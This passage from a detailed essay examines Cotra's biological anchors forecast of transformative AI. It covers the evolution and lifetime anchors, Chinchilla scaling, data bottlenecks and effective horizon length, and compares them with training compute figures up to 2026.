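She also saw ways to search with less computation than evolution used. Food and space determine how many animals live at once, and the number is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also plays a large part in which animals survive, so survival is a noisy test of a design, and engineers could build less noisy ones. Despite these reasons to lower her median, Cotra left it at 10^41, partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as the chemistry inside early animals with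 few or no neurons. She gave the distribution a long tail towards lower values.

### The cost of a world

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that simulating every neuron in history wouldn't reproduce evolution. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so the simulation would have to include those too. Even AlphaGo's developers had to compute the state of the Go board along with the program that played on it.

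Sempere didn't know how large or detailed the world would have to be. At the low end he mentioned the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At the high end he imagined a planet like Earth with a realistic atmosphere, and pointed to a £1.2 billion weather-prediction supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Neither example takes much computation compared with the worms. Running Minecraft for all 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the weather computer would take 6 × 10^32, less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's total. The objection therefore matters only if intelligence needs a far more detailed world than a weather forecast does.

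One reader replied by calculating how detailed an environment the existing figure could accommodate. Adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second for the environment would barely change a total of 10^25. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is roughly one high-end graphics card per 10-by-10-metre square, which the reader thought was probably enough. But it is only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. Giving each worm's surroundings 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a good graphics card provides, would raise the anchor by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP.

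The reader didn't think the worms mattered much and would have reserved detailed graphics for creatures the size of people. That may be right, but then it is hard to see why the total should come entirely from the worms' neurons. Sempere worried that the division into squares would be difficult in practice, because the world has to stay consistent as animals and objects move between squares.

Cotra had considered environments elsewhere in her draft. She expected text and images, which take almost no computation to supply, to be enough to train a transformative model. For models that do need a simulated world, she noted that game-playing systems use about as much computation as the games they play, and she saw no reason for the worlds' share to grow faster than the models'. This is a good answer for the anchors that resemble present-day training. It is less convincing for the evolution anchor,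 which resembles that training least, although a system could conceivably use 10^41 FLOP by playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment, which the anchor leaves out. They did this during a 2023 mentoring programme and gave up after about twenty hours. The simplest environment that could produce intelligence would presumably hold a smaller population too. Once a forecaster has guessed both, the estimate depends on how much computation evolution might have needed rather than how much it used. The anchor had seemed attractive because evolution really happened, and Ahuja and Schmidt saw that it would lose this advantage.

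### What to search through

According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report listed three requirements for rerunning evolution: a complex environment, a way to connect the evolving minds to it through something like bodies and senses, and a space of possible designs to search. The space of designs is a harder problem than the environment. Lin didn't expect the environment to hold up progress, given the state of virtual reality, though it might take a significant share of the computation.

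Evolution varied genomes, which direct the growth of brains, and a small change to a genome often produces a slightly different animal that still works. Nobody knows how to specify a comparable space of computer programs that contains a general intelligence and could be searched in the time available. A budget of 10^41 FLOP determines how many designs researchers can test, but they still have to decide what to vary. If the space they choose contains no suitable design, no amount of computation will find one. Lin concluded that the evolution anchor can't safely serve as a bound on timelines.

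Researchers have an advantage over natural selection. They train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Evolution gets far less information from each animal, little more than whether it reproduced. Marius Hobbhahn considered evolutionary search so inefficient that he would give the evolution anchor a weight of 3% instead of Cotra's 10%.

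But gradient descent helps only within a space of models that someone has already chosen. Cotra allowed for this in the 10% she gave to "none of these", which includes the possibility that no available method could find the right model. Her estimate looks more reasonable now than when Lin questioned it, because one broad family of networks has since learned to converse, write software and do mathematics. This is evidence that the space researchers already use contains very capable models, though it doesn't prove that the space contains everything a transformative model needs.

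### Other totals for evolution

Ahuja and Schmidt also collected other people's estimates. A blogger called meanderingmoose estimated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil calculated how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could power at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit, and got 10^45 FLOP.

Erdil also raised a selection effect. Only a planet where intelligence evolved can have anyone making these estimates, so Earth may have been unusually lucky. Evolution might typically have to be rerun many times before it produced intelligence again, and he thought this could raise Cotra's figure by as much as six orders of magnitude.

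Since no animal computes at the Landauer limit, Ahuja and Schmidt redid the sunlight estimate with lower efficiencies. Evolution performed at most 6 × 10^40 FLOP if living things turned energy into computation as efficiently as the human brain does, and at most 2 × 10^40 FLOP if they were only as efficient as the human body as a whole. Both figures are slightly below Cotra's.

The close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Over 10^16 seconds, that sunlight would power nearly 10^47 FLOP, about a million times the brain-based limit. That limit is presumably based on only a small share of the energy, and choosing a different share could move it by several orders of magnitude.

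The worked example from the start of the report shows how these totals would change the date. In that example, effective compute grows tenfold about every four years and never slows down.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Year affordable in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, at the body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 | 2071 |
| Nervous systems of tiny animals (Cotra) | 10^41 | 2074 |
| Sunlight, at the Landauer limit | 10^45 | 2091 |
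| Cotra's figure plus Erdil's full selection effect | 10^47 | 2099 |
| Every molecule on Earth | 10^60 | 2153 |

Ahuja and Schmidt's revision moves the date by three years. The larger totals move it by decades, but they are for increasingly literal simulations of Earth's history, and nobody proposes to build AI by simulating molecules.

### How much the evolution anchor matters

None of this makes much difference to Cotra's forecast. The anchor has a weight of 10%, so even if it required infinite computation, the probability of transformative AI would fall by at most ten percentage points at any date. Before 2040 it would hardly change, because almost all of that 10% is on amounts of computation far larger than anyone could afford by then. Sempere agreed. He suggested a change of about 0.1% for people who keep careful track of their forecasts and don't much care about this anchor, and around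 10% for those who would replace all of its weight with much longer timelines.

His objection matters more to people who distrust the other anchors. Someone may doubt that neural networks will ever be enough and still accept that rerunning all of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as a person. Sempere had found that argument forceful. For people who hold this view, the evolution anchor is most of the reason to expect transformative AI this century.

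Even on Cotra's own figures, that reason is weaker than it seems. Suppose that by 2100 a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP, which is her limit, and that the biggest buyer spends 1% of an economy that has grown by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020. That would buy about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, and better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 50,000. They might well do so for the learning, but better learning algorithms don't reduce the computation needed to simulate a world. If simulating the environment took a large share of the computation, a rerun of evolution could stay unaffordable for the whole century.

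### One human lifetime

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by age 32, roughly when Cotra supposed people reach peak productivity. That is only ten times the computation that went into AlphaStar. Moravec's 1990s estimate of the brain's computing power would give 10^23 FLOP instead, and Sandberg's would give 10^25.

Cotra chose her thousandfold multiplier "somewhat arbitrarily", but machines certainly trained on far more experience than people get. GPT-3's training text would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played for two hundred lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for ten thousand. Evolution may also give babies some abilities from the start, such as a feeling for faces or for how objects move. Cotra also likened a lifetime of learning to the energy used to manufacture something. Paul Christiano had informally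 compared human-made products with their natural counterparts for her, and found that the human-made ones take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make.

That gave a median of 10^27 FLOP, but Cotra still thought the anchor was unlikely to be right. For a training run to take so little compute, a model much smaller than a brain would have to be enough, and it would have to learn from tasks that last a few seconds. Otherwise, researchers would need to find a way within a few years to train a large model on far less data than the trends implied.

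Her other argument was the economic one behind her cut at the low end, that some company would already have built a system this cheap. Above AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, she increased the share of the original probability she kept by an equal amount for each order of magnitude, until she kept all of it at 10^27. A requirement of 10^25 therefore kept half of its original probability.

The economic argument is sound for amounts of computation that companies had already tried. It weakens quickly above them, because AlphaStar was the largest run of 2019 and nobody had yet seen a larger one fail. The argument also doesn't fit well with Cotra's definition of the requirement, which gives researchers two to five years to work out a design, because a company that had the money in 2019 might still have lacked those years of work. Cotra partly allowed for this by tapering the cut, but a gentler taper would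 have been just as easy to defend.

### An algorithm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, took the objection further. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a particular learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that people could understand it but haven't yet discovered it. He also assumed that they will discover it before anyone builds transformative AI in another way. He didn't fully believe these assumptions.

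In that case, both of Cotra's arguments fail. Her estimates of model size and training data come from neural networks, so they may not apply to a different kind of algorithm. And companies can't have run an algorithm that nobody has discovered, however much money they had.

Byrnes also rejected the thousandfold multiplier. He argued that an artificial version of the brain's algorithm should learn from about as little experience as the brain does. He thought the manufacturing comparison counted human inefficiency twice. He estimated that simulating a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s on existing chips would use about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts. That figure already includes the inefficiency of human engineering, and multiplying it by another thousand would imply 200 megawatts.

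Byrnes expected the right multiplier to be well below one. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor is a much slower way to multiply two numbers than having a laptop multiply them directly. Similarly, some circuits of about thirty neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace them with a single sine function. Cotra's 10^24 FLOP is roughly the computation needed to imitate the neurons, and Byrnes thought that people who understood the algorithm could skip most of it.

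On these assumptions he gave at least a 25% chance that training would cost under $10 million, and about the same chance that less than ten years would pass between the discovery and industrial use. Neural networks had taken about seven years to go from AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made them popular in 2012, to GPT-2 in 2019. He thought a new algorithm could reach industrial use faster because the chips, the money and many of the skills would already exist.

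Byrnes is right that the economic argument can't rule out an undiscovered algorithm. But Cotra was estimating what 2020 methods could do after a few years of work, and his scenario depends on a breakthrough that might take much longer. Her model assumed steady algorithmic progress, and such a breakthrough would appear in it as a sudden drop in the computation required. His version of the anchor also can't produce a date, because if the computation is already affordable, the date depends on when somebody finds the algorithm, and trends in chips and spending can't predict that. Yudkowsky pointed to the same gap when he said that knowledge was the factor nobody could graph.

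The two extreme anchors are arguably parts of one process. On this view, evolution did the brain's early training, a child's experience only completes it, and an artificial network has to do both. That would explain why a lifetime of learning seems to take so little computation. But the genome's size limits this explanation. It holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 10^14 or more synapses one by one, so whatever evolution passes on must be mostly rules for growing and learning.

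### Twenty lifetimes, or a few seconds

Training runs have now passed the lifetime figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty times that figure, and that GPT-5 took about fifty times and GPT-4.5 more than a hundred times. Runs of this size are becoming common. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028.

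Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" allows for exceptions, and guessed that the largest models had used more, perhaps around 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

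Developers have spent tens or hundreds of lifetimes of computation on single models, yet the world economy is not growing ten times faster. This refutes the simplest version of the anchor, that a machine given roughly a brain's lifetime of computation would be transformative regardless of its algorithm. It doesn't refute Byrnes's version, because he assumed that nobody has the right algorithm yet.

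Cotra's version is harder to test, because her median of 10^28 FLOP assumes 2020 methods. If algorithms have become ten times more efficient since then, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 10^27 FLOP in 2020, which was her median before the cut. If they have become a hundred times more efficient, it is equivalent to 10^28. In that case, anyone who was sure of the lifetime anchor should have expected about even odds of transformative AI by now, and its absence is evidence against the anchor by a factor of only about two.

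The same conversion applies to Cotra's low-end cut, which was for 2020 methods. She expected the requirement to fall in later years, possibly even below 10^23 FLOP. So the cut isn't refuted just because nearly all of today's leading models took between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, a range to which she had given reduced probability. These models' success does count against her reasoning for the cut. Companies hadn't yet tried this very valuable range of computation in 2020, so the lack of profit from it was weak evidence about what it could do. If ten or a hundred times more computation turns out to be enough for transformative AI, the requirement could still fall between the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon anchor, which together had only a quarter of her weight.

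No training run has come near the evolution anchor. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP equals ten seconds of animal evolution, and Nesov's guess for the largest Claude models equals thirty. Models with that little training can use language, which took evolution the whole 600 million years to produce. But they learned from text that people had already written, so they don't show that researchers could match evolution if they started from nothing, as Lin assumes they would have to. Researchers can start from human writing instead, and as long as that works they don't need to repeat evolution's search.

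## Setting a model's size and training data from the brain

The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on computation that has already happened in nature. Cotra's three neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, estimate the computation needed to train an artificial network of roughly the brain's size. She needed three inputs for these estimates: the network's speed, its number of parameters and the amount of training data.

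### From synapses to parameters

The model's figure for the brain's computing speed comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith compared several methods, including counting the signals that pass through synapses, scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can roughly imitate, as Moravec did with the retina, and using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. His main estimates ran from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 was needed.

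Cotra adjusted Carlsmith's central figure to 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". Epoch AI explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words.

To convert a model's speed in FLOP per second into its size in parameters, Cotra estimated how many FLOP per second each parameter accounts for. In common types of neural network, a parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass (each time the network processes an input). She expected a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second. She based this range on how often synapses fire (about 0.1 to 2 times a second), how fast people read (about four words a second) and how quickly they react to events (in a quarter of a second, or a tenth for fighter pilots). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1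 to 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter.

A model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, towards the high end, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data and researchers would try to economise. That gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the report uses ten FLOP per parameter, which gives 10^15 parameters.

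For the training data, Cotra used a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs:

training examples = 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8

With this exponent, a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as much data. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives about 6 × 10^14 examples. If the model runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, training takes roughly 6 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of effective horizon length, the amount of experience behind each training signal. Cotra relied heavily on experiments that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020.

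The formula doesn't quite reproduce Cotra's published medians. With the short-horizon anchor's 32 seconds, it gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, while her median is 10^31. For the long-horizon anchor, the two figures agree to within a factor of about two. She drew the inputs from distributions, so their central values needn't multiply to exactly her medians, but a factor of twenty is large. In the worked example, it makes a difference of about five years.

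The choice of model size matters more, because larger networks need both more examples and more computation per example. Under Cotra's law, training computation grows as the 1.8th power of the parameter count, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a sixtieth of the computation.

### Chinchilla

In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann reported that the largest language models of the time were too big for their training data. The team trained more than 400 models to find the best combination of model size and data for a fixed amount of computation. They found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one). To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was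 trained on 300 billion tokens using about the same amount of computation.

So the exponent in Cotra's data formula should have been about 1. Correcting it could move the forecast for transformative AI later or earlier, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed.

Cotra took the model's size from the brain, so she held it fixed. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens, roughly ten times as many examples as her formula gives. All else equal, training then takes ten times the computation, and the date in the worked example becomes about four years later. In her 2022 update, she therefore treated Chinchilla as a reason to think that training would need more data than she had assumed.

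Now suppose that the target is a level of performance, such as Gopher's. Hoffmann's team fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. For N parameters and D tokens,

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Gopher's size and data give a loss of about 1.99. A model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens gives the same loss. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the smaller model takes less than a third as much, and the developer can afford to train a model that performs this well about two years sooner.

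Readers of Cotra's update argued over which calculation applied. One pointed out that the old training method still worked, so discovering a better one could only reduce the compute needed to reach a goal. Another replied that the answer depends on whether evolution trained the brain efficiently. If it did, a brain-sized network needs the amount of data that is best for its size, and Chinchilla had raised the estimate of that amount. The first reader understood the argument but thought the assumption that evolution was efficient was surely wrong.

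There is good reason to doubt that a model needs to be as large as the brain. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in twice as much each second, while a company can often collect more. Evolution may therefore have made brains much larger than they would need to be if experience were easier to get, and a far smaller network trained on far more data might match them. By age 32, a person has had about 10^9 seconds of experience, or a few millionths of a second for each of the brain's 3 × 10^14 synapses. Chinchilla used 20 tokens of training data per parameter, which would take a person several seconds to read.

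Other commenters thought this comparison was unfair to the brain. One counted the senses as supplying a million bits per second, which comes to a few bits per synapse and makes the brain's size look much better matched to its data. People also choose what to pay attention to, so they may learn more from each second than a network does from unsorted web pages. A larger network learns faster from the same data. Someone who thinks people are intelligent mostly because they learn fast could reasonably keep the brain-sized model even if a smaller one scored as well on tests after enough training.

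It is still better to hold performance fixed than size, because a developer wants a system that can do the work and has no reason to match the brain's size for its own sake. In Cotra's framework, a better training recipe counts as algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute requirement. Even with the size fixed, her short-horizon figure needs little correction. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so 3 × 10^14 parameters and 6 × 10^15 tokens require about 10^31 FLOP, which was already her median.

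### Whether money can buy the data

All of this assumes that the training data exist. The commenter greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, thought data might be scarcer than computation. He considered GPT-3's developers lucky because people had already written the text needed to train it to predict the next word. If that method stopped working, he said, nobody would know what to do with more computation. He also doubted that anyone could tell whether the text contained enough to learn from. For example, a model that learned physics would better predict the answers printed at the back of some physics textbooks, but nobody knew whether there were enough such pages, or how to check that a model had learned the physics.

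Kokotajlo replied that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 trained professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect examples. He added that people become generally intelligent on very little data, and that data needs to be obtainable for only one transformative task. He thought Cotra's 10% for "none of these" already covered the risk, and he attributed about half of that 10% to a severe shortage of data or environments.

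The professionals couldn't supply much data by writing it themselves. Typing a word every second for 2,000 hours a year, they would produce about 7 × 10^10 words in five years, less than a quarter of the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. Kokotajlo's plan works only if a small amount of expert data is as useful as a much larger amount of ordinary text, or if the experts build environments that generate data on their own. greghb replied that researchers had started with tasks for which data was easy to buy, such as translation and video labelling, so these examples make buying data look easier than it generally is.

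Kokotajlo was wrong about the 10%, which Cotra defined as the chance that no anchor would work "even given access to the requisite data and environments". A shortage of data is therefore an additional risk. She acknowledged that risk elsewhere, in a passage that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes. She expected her model to overstate the chances of transformative AI in the very short term, such as 2025, partly because the datasets might not be ready.

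Anyone more worried about data can still follow his suggestion and raise the figure in the spreadsheet, for example to 25%. Shrinking the other weights in proportion would lower the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to about 38%. That change is noticeable but much smaller than the effect of many other choices in the model.

Karnofsky took the objection seriously but expected researchers to overcome it. He thought Cotra should have said more about data, and pointed out that developers could record researchers at work and design products that collect data. He also thought that science and engineering, which might be enough for a transformation, leave unusually good digital records.

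### Smaller models and made-to-order data

A brain-sized model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, far more than ordinary text could supply. A commenter under Cotra's update cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. Later open datasets reached 15 and 30 trillion tokens, but the model would need 200 times as many as the larger one contains.

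Developers have avoided the problem by training much smaller models. They rarely publish the sizes of their leading systems, but the computation used in training allows a rough estimate. At Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used, would train a model with about 9 × 10^11 parameters, less than 1/300 of Cotra's median. The estimate is rough because developers often train small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run, and some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

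Cotra compares a model's parameters to a brain's synapses. A mouse has about 10^12 synapses, and models with about that many parameters now write software and do mathematics. In 2020 she thought her framework implied that the models of the time should be substantially less capable than mice, and she was unsure what that meant for tasks like coding. For many kinds of intellectual work, the brain's size turned out to be far too high an estimate of the model size needed.

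This doesn't prove that a transformative model can be equally small, since no current system has transformed the economy. If one could be 300 times smaller than Cotra assumed, her formula would cut the requirement by a factor of nearly 30,000, which would make the forecast in the worked example about 18 years earlier.

The sources of training data have also changed. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that training data can't keep growing exponentially. It argues that software progress doesn't depend on that growth, because it consists of getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data. Developers now supplement good internet text, partly with synthetic data that other models write, and pay experts for "trajectories", or records of how they carried out a task.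 They also build environments for reinforcement learning, including a kind Forethought describes in which a model has to reproduce a piece of software that people wrote.

This is close to what Kokotajlo said money would buy. But it works best where a computer can check the result, and progress has been uneven, as greghb might have expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares easily checked software tasks with a broader set from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It estimates that when results are easy to check, AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 20 times longer. The post's author had expected about four times. Training environments are easier to build when results are easy to check, which probably explains part of the gap. Forethought's full title adds that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence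 explosion, and the evidence fits that view better than either commenter's original position.

### Whether the architecture would keep improving

Even with enough data and computation, neural networks might be unable to reach general intelligence. Jennifer Lin raised this possibility in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022), along with doubts about searching for a suitable design. A theorem shows that a large enough simple network can approximate almost any function. Some people found this reassuring, but Lin argued that it is no evidence that deep learning will lead to transformative AI, because a network that could represent the right function might never learn it in training. There is a mathematical theory of how simple networks learn, and she suggested that a similar theory for other architectures might show where they stop improving, though she said she had no crisp argument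 that they do stop.

A commenter on the review thought the dispute came down to intuition. The commenter read Lin as giving about a 50% chance that the brain relies on some special architecture that researchers couldn't reach by scaling or search, and Cotra as giving 10%. The commenter's own estimate was 5%.

Yudkowsky had made a prediction that is easier to test. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model, would level off at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes this passage. Karnofsky thought that something close to that architecture was a strong contender for transformative AI, given decades of further innovation.

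Karnofsky's version has held up better. Systems descended from GPT have gone well past GPT-4, but their developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning. Nobody has therefore run the test exactly as Yudkowsky described it. By 2025 some observers thought the original method was reaching its limits. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* cites GPT-4.5, which used nearly ten times as much computation as GPT-4 and disappointed many people. Others replied that people had compared it with models that had much more reinforcement learning, and that a tenfold increase is small compared with the hundredfold increases between earlier generations. They took Anthropic's later Mythos model as a sign that larger networks and longer initial training still improve models.

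None of this settles Lin's question, because an architecture can improve for a long time and still stop short of general intelligence, but it should reduce the doubt. Suppose the progress since 2022 was five times as likely if these architectures can reach general intelligence as if they can't. Someone who started with Lin's 50% doubt would now have about 17%, and someone who started with Cotra's 10% would have about 2%.

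## What effective horizon length means and how much it moves the date

Cotra told Filan that effective horizon length was the second most important number in her model, after the brain's computing speed. Her values for it range from one second to a billion seconds, so this term alone can change the training requirement by nine orders of magnitude.

### What counts as one example

Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, using evidence about whether each step helps. Cotra defined effective horizon length as the average amount of data, measured in subjective seconds, that a model must process to show with a given confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, published by AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting scenario AI 2027, quotes her definition.

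She gave Filan several examples. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback at once, so its horizon is about one second, the bottom of her scale. A StarCraft program whose only feedback is whether it won a ten-minute game has a horizon of 600 seconds. If a model works on a college maths problem for an hour before checking the answer, the horizon is 3,600 seconds, and if a supervisor judges its work after two weeks, the horizon is over a million seconds. The longest horizon is that of an animal whose only feedback, after years of life, is whether it reproduced.

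Besides waiting time, Cotra's definition covers noisy or misleading feedback, chance in the consequences of an action, and inputs that are rare but important. In conversation with Filan, she described the idea more narrowly. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its answers needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. A model making coffee must walk to the kitchen, put on the pot, wait for it to boil and pour, in that order, before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. She assumed that the scaling law behind her data estimate already included ordinary noise. She worried more about horizons because they were growing. Systems that played Atari games in 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, while those of the Dota and StarCraft systems in 2020 were five to ten minutes.

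A long task can have a short horizon. Cotra expected a customer-service model to have a horizon much shorter than a phone call, because most of what it has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

### Why Cotra expected long horizons

A transformative model trained in 2020 would have had to double the economy by about 2024. Cotra thought it would need to either take over a wide range of jobs or enormously speed up research, and that either would require learning new skills about as efficiently as a person does. After decades of use, gradient descent still needed far more experience than people do to learn a skill, so she expected researchers to use it to find a model with its own, better way of learning. This approach is called meta-learning.

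The human ability to learn evolved through selection over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra reasoned that it might take about that long to tell which of two similar models was the better learner. In one version of training a model to learn, many copies of it would compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for years of subjective time.

She also estimated the cost of training a smaller model, one that can learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3 × 10^9 parameters, that runs at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Her formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had trained one.

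The video-game case weakens the argument for year-long horizons. Its horizon is an hour because an hour is long enough to see whether the model has learned the game. Each of evolution's tests took a generation because survival and reproduction were the only criteria, but engineers can choose quicker tests. They would need year-long horizons only for abilities that take months to observe, such as learning to work in a new field of research. An automated scientist may need such abilities, but that doesn't show that efficient learning in general takes a year to test.

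### From seconds to FLOP

Cotra divided her scale into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000: one second to 1,000, 1,000 to a million, and a million to a billion. Within each range she considered every order of magnitude equally likely. Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, apparently by mistake. Epoch AI gives a million seconds, which fits the other ranges. Her formula for the training requirement multiplies the model's FLOP per subjective second, the horizon and the number of examples. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and with a round 10^13 examples, a one-second horizon requires 10^29 FLOP. But her scaling law gives 60 times as many examples, about 6 × 10^14. The table shows both cases.

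| Horizon | Seconds | FLOP with 10^13 examples | FLOP with 6 × 10^14 examples | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, roughly | 1 | 10^29 | 6 × 10^30 | |
| Middle of the short range | 32 | 3 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| One-hour problem | 3,600 | 4 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^34 | |
| Middle of the medium range | 32,000 | 3 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Project judged after 12 days | 1,000,000 | 10^35 | 6 × 10^36 | |
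| Middle of the long range | 32,000,000 | 3 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

All three of her medians lie between the two estimates. Dividing each median by its horizon gives between 3 × 10^29 and 3 × 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon, so the 10^30 that Astral Codex Ten used in its original summary is a good single figure.

The difference in horizon alone accounts for six orders of magnitude, but her medians rise by seven from the short-horizon range to the long one. Epoch AI's guide gives the same two medians as 10^32 and 10^37, which are five orders apart.

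### From FLOP to years

In the worked example, effective compute grows 1.74-fold a year, so a millionfold increase takes about 25 years. If it grew fourfold a year, the same increase would take about ten.

Cotra's own trends initially fall between these rates. From 2025, her doubling times for spending, chip prices and algorithms imply combined growth of 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year, so six orders of magnitude take 14 to 17 years. In the early 2040s, spending reaches her ceiling of 1% of the largest economy, and growth slows to about the rate in the worked example. For a long-horizon model, much of the wait would come after this slowdown.

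In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the choice of horizon "doesn't register much" next to the rate of algorithmic progress, because the forecast has to cross twelve orders of magnitude. By his own figures, though, the horizon matters about as much as the error in the growth rate that he blamed for the wrong date. He wrote that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, a difference of ten years. Moving from the short horizon to the long one adds about eleven years at the slower rate. At the faster rate it adds six, which is still a lot to anyone who expects transformative AI around 2030.

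Alexander also had a better argument, which was that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so a forecaster who keeps only a horizon of hours to days gets nearly the same median. Cotra, who had run similar checks, told Filan that weighting all six anchors equally, or using only the three neural-network anchors, gave much the same chance of transformative AI within thirty years. But weighting all six equally considerably changed the chances for the next five and ten years, and Open Philanthropy cared most about the early end of the curve. The anchors also cancel only while the horizon is unknown, and anyone who learned that it was short or long would have to move the date by years or decades.

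A long horizon could cause a further delay that the biological anchors model leaves out. Filan asked whether a huge training run might take decades to finish even once someone could pay for it. Cotra replied that developers can process examples in parallel, for instance 100 million of them in 1,000 steps of 100,000 each. But if every example lasts a year, those 1,000 steps take 1,000 subjective years, and the AI has to run a thousand times faster than a person to finish in one calendar year. She was unsure whether this would work for the longest horizons and thought the delay might push the late end of her forecast later.

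### One average for many skills

No real training run has a single horizon. A StarCraft player needs reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. A language model can learn grammar from neighbouring words, but it needs several chapters of a novel to learn that characters should stay consistent. The formula takes one number, so Cotra had to average these horizons, and she had heard several views on what the average would be.

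Some people expected a model to learn nearly everything from predicting words or images, which would keep the average example short. Others thought some fixed share of the examples would have to be long, and these would largely determine the average. If 1% of examples last a year and the rest last a second, the average is more than three and a half days.

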